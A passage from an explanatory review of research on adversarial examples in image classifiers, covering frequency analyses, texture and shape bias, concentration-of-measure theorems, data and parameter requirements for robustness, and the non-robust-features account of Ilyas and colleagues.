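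Yin and colleagues tested the idea by running PGD on every test image and taking the Fourier transform of the successful perturbations. Against a standard network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they contained more fine detail than photographs, which are heavily weighted towards low frequencies. Against a robust network, the perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like photographs. The frequency content of a perturbation therefore depends on the network under attack, and also on how the attacker searches.

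We should not expect filtering out fine detail to remove the problem. If a perturbation has equal energy in every frequency component, the low-frequency filter that Jo and Bengio used would leave 37% of its energy and about 61% of its ℓ2 length. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search among the frequencies that remain. Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns with an ℓ2 length of 4, eight times the usual budget, to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network was highly sensitive to these patterns at all but the lowest frequencies. Several researchers had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail, and Yin and colleagues use this sensitivity to explain why it did not work.

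Wang and colleagues tried to make the network itself less sensitive to fine detail. They had noticed that the small grids of weights in the first layer vary more smoothly in robust networks than in standard ones. Smooth grids respond only weakly to high frequencies, so the researchers smoothed the grids of a standard network directly. This added little robustness compared with adversarial training. Against PGD with a budget of about 8/255, smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, while adversarial training gave 40.3%. On ordinary images, smoothing lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%, while adversarial training gave 70.7%.

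Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture. This is further evidence that adversarial examples are not tied to any one frequency band.

### Classifying from small patches

Besides the frequency of patterns, or how fine they are, a network could use their positions relative to each other. To test whether it needs this information, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use it. They started from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced most of its 3 by 3 grids of weights with single weights, so that no unit responds to more than a small patch of the image. The resulting BagNet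 computes logits for each patch separately and averages them, so moving whole patches around would leave the average unchanged.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels from images of 224 by 224, the BagNet ranked the correct class among its five highest logits for 87.6% of images. This top-5 accuracy fell to 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet's, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. The most influential patches show how small patches can be enough. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

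The BagNets prove that local evidence is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. Whether ordinary networks work the same way needs separate evidence, and Brendel and Bethge tested this by hiding parts of an image. If z is the logit of a class, a BagNet satisfies

z(x) − z(x with all parts hidden) = Σᵢ [ z(x) − z(x with part i hidden) ]

as long as the hidden parts are further apart than the width of a patch. Each part contributes the same amount of evidence whatever the others show, so five loose wheels would count for more than a complete bicycle. VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, came close to satisfying the equation for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It also kept an accuracy of 79.4%, down from 90.1%, on images scrambled into textures that people found much harder to recognise.

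Deeper networks behaved less like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge used a BagNet to find the 100 most informative squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which together cover about an eighth of the image, and hid them. The average probability of the leading class fell to 15% for VGG-16 but only to 37% for ResNet-152, which has 152 layers. The scrambling method does not work for ResNets, so they could not be compared that way.

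### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared how networks and people classify images in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the textures of another, to combine, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked a category.

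Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These shares leave out a substantial number of answers that matched neither cue. Instructions do not explain the difference, because people told to choose the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape. The networks favoured texture less strongly when the researchers made the images by filling an object's silhouette with another object's texture.

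Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the preference comes from the architecture or the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which makes texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images classified by shape in 81% of the cue-conflict decisions, up from 22%. Its top-5 accuracy on new stylised images was 79.0%, compared with 10.0% for a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use larger shapes when the data require it, but ordinary ImageNet photographs do not.

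In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Katherine Hermann and colleagues also looked for the cause in training. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), summarize the paper as finding that the bias comes mainly from the training objective and from data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images. Techniques such as blurring the images raised the preference for shape more than changing the architecture did.

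### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues challenged the cue-conflict test. A network that classifies by texture when the two cues disagree may not depend on texture when they agree, since texture may just be the more conspicuous cue. The images may also favour texture, because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object and carries over colours and pieces of outline from the texture image. People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

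They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people took part and answered by choosing written category names. The table gives each participant group's or network's accuracy on the altered images as a share of its accuracy on the originals.

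| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
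| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The second conclusion is less secure than the first because, by their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A larger drop in accuracy after shuffling may therefore partly reflect a stronger intervention. It is safer to compare networks with people on the same intervention. When smoothing weakened texture, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy, against 2% for people. It depended more than people did on both texture and shape.

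Shuffling also creates artificial edges and cuts through local patterns as well as rearranging them. In a 6 by 6 grid the pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches fit wholly inside one piece. A BagNet would probably also do badly on such images, even though it ignores how patches are arranged.

Part of the dispute is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues class the parts of an object as local shape. A flamingo's beak in a BagNet patch could count as either. Both sets of results fit the view that older networks rely on small local structures more than people do.

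Newer training narrows the difference. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from augmentation methods that resemble the test. CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, came within 3.1 percentage points of people in every column. The newest design in the table, ConvNeXt, dates from 2022.

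Outlines alone can also determine a network's answer. Wang, Yong and colleagues drew closed shapes from up to 51 coefficients, with no surface texture, and adjusted the coefficients to raise the probability of a chosen class. With enough detail in the outline, they succeeded for more than 96% of the thousand ImageNet classes on most of the seven networks they tested. Some shapes were easy to recognise, such as one for the tench, while the one for the golden retriever was more abstract. Like the fooling images of 2014, these shapes were found by a search, so they show that networks respond to outlines but not how much outlines affect the classification of a photograph.

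### Does texture reliance explain adversarial examples?

A preference for visible texture cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because small perturbations leave visible texture as intact as shape. The panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon still had a panda's fur, so a network that used fur as people see it would have classified the image correctly. If texture contributes to such errors, the network must be responding to surface details too faint for people to notice.

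One test would be whether training on stylised images raises robust accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this, because they measured resistance to common distortions such as noise, blur and fog, which involve no search for the worst case. Even for common distortions, robustness is only loosely linked to a preference for shape. They used a benchmark of 15 distortions, on which a lower error score is better. The network trained only on stylised images strongly preferred shape but scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered the score to 69.3. Burgert and colleagues cite 2021 work by Mummadi and colleagues suggesting that stylised training may improve robustness independently of any change in shape bias.

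The reverse test is whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Yin and colleagues found that it makes them rely more on low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a glass-like blur from 56.8% to 80.2%, but lowered accuracy in artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, from 90.0% to 72.6%. Low frequencies are not the same as shape, however, since blobs of colour were enough for 30% accuracy on ImageNet. Showing that networks rely more on shape after adversarial training would take a cue-conflict or suppression test on robust networks.

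Local evidence could still contribute to vulnerability. Brendel and Bethge suggest that networks base their decisions on many weak local regularities. If so, a perturbation could shift many of them slightly, and the shifts would add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. This would require many of the regularities to be non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse.

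## From 2018: Whether high dimension or scarce data makes vulnerability unavoidable

Researchers had mostly looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the networks themselves, such as their linearity, their tilted boundaries or the cues they pick up. From 2018, several groups asked instead whether any classifier of inputs with thousands of dimensions must have errors close to almost every input, or whether the usual data sets are too small for a classifier to learn a robust rule. Both ideas led to theorems, but how far these apply to photographs depends on their assumptions.

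### Why most points lie near an edge

If one half of a sphere of radius 1 is painted red, then in three dimensions 55% of the surface is either red or within 0.1 of the red half. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, less than one part in 7 million of the surface is more than 0.1 away from the red half.

The reason is that the squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so each of the 3,072 coordinates is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in size. A point's distance from the plane that divides the two halves is the size of one coordinate, so nearly all points lie within a few hundredths of the plane. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Nearly all points also lie in or close to any other region that covers half the sphere, however irregular its shape, because a half sphere has less of the surface close to it than any other region of the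 same size. This last fact is an isoperimetric inequality.

### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier has to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it perfectly.

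They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million others. They then ran PGD, but projected the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its true class never changed. This search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

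The distance of 0.18 seems less small compared with the gap of 0.3 between the two spheres. Even a perfect rule, with its boundary halfway between them, would classify a point differently after it moved outwards by 0.15. The existence of any errors near ordinary points is more surprising, because 20 million random tests had found none.

Gilmer and colleagues explained this with a theorem. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

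Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a normal distribution lies. Errors are furthest from the other points when they all sit in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows only 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit.

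The theorem ties vulnerability to the error rate, but it doesn't rule out a network that makes no errors. One of the three designs squares its weighted sums, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. This network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When it trained on an unlimited supply of points, all the coefficients fell in this range, and it had no adversarial examples. When it trained on one million points, more than 300 fell outside the range, although the estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. For a typical point, the effects of the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but a search can find errors by moving the point along the axes where the coefficients are wrong.

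*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to solve the task robustly using a modest amount of data. The method relies on the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart.

### Theorems for any classifier

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any space with the same property. They described a space by its concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie more than a distance b from a region containing at least half of them. They proved that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

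Suppose that at least half of the inputs lie further than b from every error. By the definition of α, at most a share α(b) of all inputs can lie further than b from this half. But every error lies further than b from it, and errors make up more than α(b) of all inputs, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again extends the result from half of the inputs to nearly all of them.

For spheres, cubes and many other standard spaces, α(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. If a classifier has any fixed error rate, such as 1%, most inputs then lie within a distance proportional to 1/√n of an error, on a scale where a typical input has length 1. The theorem assumes an error rate above zero and a space of images that concentrates in this way. Mahloujifar and colleagues left to future work whether natural images concentrate like this.

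Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even classifiers without errors. They considered the cube of all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, which is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube. They also assumed that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with a different answer, with a probability of at least

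1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, while opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart.

The result is much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm, which most experiments use. At the usual budget of 8/255, the same formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A better proof would not strengthen it much, because some regions of the cube come close to the limit. The theorem also counts every change in the classifier's answer as adversarial, even if the true class changes too.

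### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

Whether the cube theorem applies to photographs depends on U. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over a box that covers half the range of each of the 3,072 values. Then U is 2 to the power 3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Real classes probably occupy a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

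Shafahi and colleagues showed that U matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's width. Adding dimensions therefore doesn't in itself make fooling easier, much as Tanay and Griffin had found with their enlarged 3s and 7s. Standard networks did become more vulnerable on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training, but the results for robust networks matched the theorem. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers trained on 56-by-56 digits, with or without adversarial training, even though the images have about the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). The researchers suggest that varied, complex classes spread out more, which lowers U.

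On MNIST, the geometry of the data would allow about five times as much robustness as a real network achieved at a similar error rate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was 1.3.

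*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumptions on photographs by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the content. As resolution increased, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, so U grew and the cube theorem no longer showed that vulnerability was unavoidable. The paper cites a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to such a small volume. Yet adversarial examples became easier to find as resolution increased, for many architectures, including some designed to be robust.

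The trend therefore matches what the concentration theorems predict, but the images do not meet the assumptions behind the prediction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A third possibility is that higher resolution adds fine detail that helps to predict the class, so the networks have additional fragile cues to learn. Enlarging digits block by block adds no such detail.

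Human vision gives another reason to doubt that vulnerability is inevitable. The cube theorem covers every rule that assigns classes to images, and a person's judgement is roughly such a rule. If photographs met the theorem's assumptions at the usual budgets, tiny changes would alter what people see in most of them. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that they do not. A robust rule therefore probably exists at these budgets, although nobody can confirm this by running PGD on a person. Even if it exists, a network might not be able to learn it from the available photographs. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the budget.

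### Errors on and off the sheet of natural images

If natural images fill only a thin sheet within the cube, an adversarial example can stay on the sheet or leave it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) separated the two cases using images whose sheet was known exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For each adversarial example PGD found, the researchers looked for the closest image the program could have drawn in the same font. That image was almost always the original, so the perturbation pointed nearly straight out of the sheet. The researchers got similar results for handwritten characters, using an approximation of the sheet.

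This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most directions in a high-dimensional space point away from a thin sheet. If the sheet has 10 dimensions and the images have 784, a random direction has only about 11% of its length along the sheet.

Stutz and colleagues also searched on the sheet by changing the program's settings instead of the pixels. They still found errors, though with more difficulty. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, they used a generative network in place of the program, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They concluded that errors on the sheet are ordinary failures to generalise, which more training images reduce. Adding ordinary training images did not change the networks' robustness to perturbations that leave the sheet.

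This distinction limits what we can learn from the two spheres. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, 499 directions run along the data, so more data can correct the kind of errors that Gilmer and colleagues found. In images of digits, most directions lead off the sheet, where there are no training images. The evidence for this comes mainly from small, simple images, and nobody knows the exact sheet for photographs.

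### Errors in random noise

Networks are worse than people at classifying photographs with visible random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that this more familiar weakness has the same source as adversarial examples.

Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary, and adding noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to every pixel value makes it wrong 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part follows a one-dimensional normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 0.1. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the boundary must be 0.23 away. The noise as a whole has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. In three dimensions,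 the noise would have a length of only 0.17. In general, for an error rate μ in noise, the distance to the boundary is

d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks follow this formula. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to find the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The robust CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

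In one of their examples, the rate of one kind of noise error predicted the distance to that wrong class fairly well, but another wrong class was about ten times closer. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the boundary with the poodle class at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found a poodle error at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

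For images with added Gaussian noise, a theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, without assuming a flat boundary. If any classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, keeping a typical noisy copy more than 0.5 from any error would require an error rate below 3 in 10 million. The theorem's assumption about the data holds because the experimenter adds the noise. It gives no such guarantee for clean photographs, where the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error depends on boundaries being nearly flat in practice. One robust MNIST network did not follow this link, since it resisted small perturbations but did no better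 in noise.

Given how often networks misclassify noisy images, these results make it unsurprising that adversarial examples are so close to the original images, but they don't explain why those errors occur. Training on noisy images did not eliminate them. With noise of σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

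### How many examples a robust rule needs

A gap like that between training and test accuracy suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a larger gap under attack in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified almost all of its training images correctly even when PGD perturbed them, but it classified only 47% of perturbed test images correctly.

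They showed how this can happen in a simple model with two classes, where each image has d values. The average image is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and the values of θ have a typical size of 1. Each value in an image has random noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), which is 7.4 when d = 3,072. A single value is therefore nearly useless for identifying the class, but all the values together are enough.

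A linear classifier can use as its weights the average of n training images, with the signs of the second class's images reversed. The score of a typical new image from the first class is then about d. One training image is enough for an error rate of at most 1%, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels when summed over the d values. The noise no longer cancels under an ℓ∞ attack, which shifts every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Each weight contains noise of size σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by about ε · d · σ/√n. This reduction stays below d only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

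Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better, since every method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs more data than ordinary learning by a factor that grows roughly as √d. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10. The proof uses the same perturbation for every image in a class, whatever the classifier, so the perturbations in this model also transfer between classifiers.

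High dimension alone does not explain the need for extra data. In a second model, every value is either −1 or 1, like the nearly black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but rounding each input value to −1 or 1 first removes the perturbation, so one example is enough. Adding this rounding step to an MNIST network gave it nearly the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1.

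Some of the extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary errors and cases where a perturbation changes the model's answer. Only ordinary errors require labels to measure, and training on unlabelled images to reduce the other part improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), as the training set grows, a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed data can rise steadily, rise with a temporary drop along the way, or fall.

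### How many parameters a smooth rule needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A robust function has a small L. They proved that if a function with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, L must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). Fitting the examples with a small, constant L therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit them at all.

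The proof relies on concentration of measure. A smooth function in high dimensions has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so it rarely fits labels that vary at random. The chance that a given function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

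Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, which has n = 60,000 training images. They replaced the number of pixels with a guess at the number of dimensions in which digits really vary, between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. By the same reasoning, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative. The theorem is also about fitting the training data, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on test images.

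The factor d depends on the same kind of assumption as the theorems about inevitability. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it, the lower limit on L falls to the order of √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that the assumption gives a stronger result than a standard bound only for functions whose L is below about √d. Even where the law holds, it gives only a minimum size, so a large network can still be vulnerable. The law may not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise in the labels.

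### Networks with random weights

Other theorems assume nothing about how images are distributed and apply to networks before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks with random weights that choose between two classes by the sign of one output. They proved that a single gradient step changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. For most inputs x, the length of the step is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, this is about 2% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image. Earlier theorems had established the same for random networks without convolutions.

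The proof uses three bounds. With high probability, the output's magnitude is at most a constant a. The gradient's length is at least a constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length remains at least 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. The network behaves almost linearly over this short distance, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for trained networks.

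The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, the most common one. Its assumption of random weights is a more serious limitation. An untrained network's answer is unrelated to what the image shows, and its output is close to zero, so a small perturbation can change the answer. Training increases the difference between the logits and also changes the gradient. Researchers began studying these effects in separate work in 2020. The theorem suggests that convolutional networks start out fragile and that any robustness must come from training.

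High dimension cannot explain transfer, the finding that the same perturbation often fools different trained networks. If two networks have independent random weights, a perturbation that raises one network's output is equally likely to raise or lower the other's. The sensitivities that trained networks share must therefore come from training and the data.

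## From 2019: Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In 2019, a group at MIT proposed that separately trained networks share the same sensitivities because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class. In this account, every network learns these patterns because they help classify ordinary photographs, and a perturbation fools the network by reversing them. To test this, the group trained networks on images that all appeared mislabeled. These networks could still classify ordinary photographs.

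### A thousand weak clues

The idea goes back to a simple model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each image has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and many weak features. Each weak feature equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

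Suppose there are 1,000 weak features and η is 0.1. One weak feature alone gives the right class only 54% of the time. But for class 1, the sum of all 1,000 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √1000, or 31.6, so it is positive 99.9% of the time. A classifier that only adds up the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.2 can lower every weak feature by that amount. This moves the mean of the sum from 100 to −100, so the first classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses its sign is still right 95% of the time.

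Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both advantages. An attacked image from class 1 usually has a strong feature near 1 and weak features that look like those of class −1. The same combination occurs without an attack in the 5% of images from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that correctly labels these images −1 also gives that label to the attacked images, which are 19 times as common. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the highest possible robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%.

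Unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' model, more data does not help here, because even the most accurate possible rule is fragile. Adversarial training does help. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of about 0.13), it makes a linear classifier rely on the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

Experiments with real images partly match the model. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy when there are many training images but can raise it when there are few, especially on MNIST. They also trained a linear classifier, without adversarial training, on only the MNIST features that correlate fairly well with the class. It was robust, and adding weaker features raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that, among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones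 tended to be fooled by smaller perturbations. Those classifiers also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that their accuracy made them fragile.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the model into general definitions. They scale each feature f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

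average of y · f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the class. It is robust if this remains true under the worst perturbation within the budget:

average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if the second average is negative. In the toy model, with a budget of 0.2, the strong feature has a first average of 0.90 and a second of 0.70. The rescaled sum of the weak features has averages of 0.95 and −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only the first average, so it doesn't favor the strong feature. For a network classifying photographs, an animal's ears are no more natural as evidence than any other pattern that predicts the class equally well.

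Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two normally distributed classes with averages μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier gives each direction i a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance in that direction. If the first direction has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the weights are 4 and 250. The classifier is almost always right, but its boundary is only 0.12 from the average image of each class.

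Robust training has the same effect as replacing each variance σ² with a larger one,

σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4),

where c depends on the budget and is zero when the budget is zero. If c is 0.1, the weights become 2.3 and 0.9. The boundary moves out to a distance of 0.97, and accuracy falls to 98%. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, with one important difference. In their account the direction of the tilt need not help to predict the class, whereas the second direction here predicts it better than the first.

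The loss of accuracy isn't always inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

### Rebuilding photographs from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took the activations of a network's second-to-last layer, g(x), as the features it uses. For each training image x, they started from a different training image chosen at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, making the distance

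‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

as small as possible. The resulting image x_r received the label of x. Features that the network uses should then match the label, while everything else comes from the random starting image and should be unrelated to it.

They built one such training set with a robust network and another with a standard network. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original photographs. The table gives the new networks' accuracy without an attack and under attacks with two different ℓ2 budgets.

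| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network produced a partly robust network, so the fragility of standard networks depends on the data as well as the training method. The images rebuilt from the standard network mostly still looked like the random starting images, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of the original photographs correctly.

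The robustness is limited. Ilyas and colleagues measured it in the ℓ2 norm, using up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second attack. Li, Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack and the ℓ∞ norm in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), and in one comparison found an accuracy of only 12.37% within 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured an accuracy of 42.2% within 3/255 but 2.0% within 8/255, where the robust network kept 61.6%.

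Crawford and colleagues think the gap arises because non-robust features return. They rebuilt the images a second time, using the network that had trained on the robust set, and the new images looked more like those from a standard network than those from a robust one. They think the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the data set. The first experiment shows that changing the data can change robustness, but the rebuilt images probably still contain fragile patterns.

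### Learning from mislabelled images

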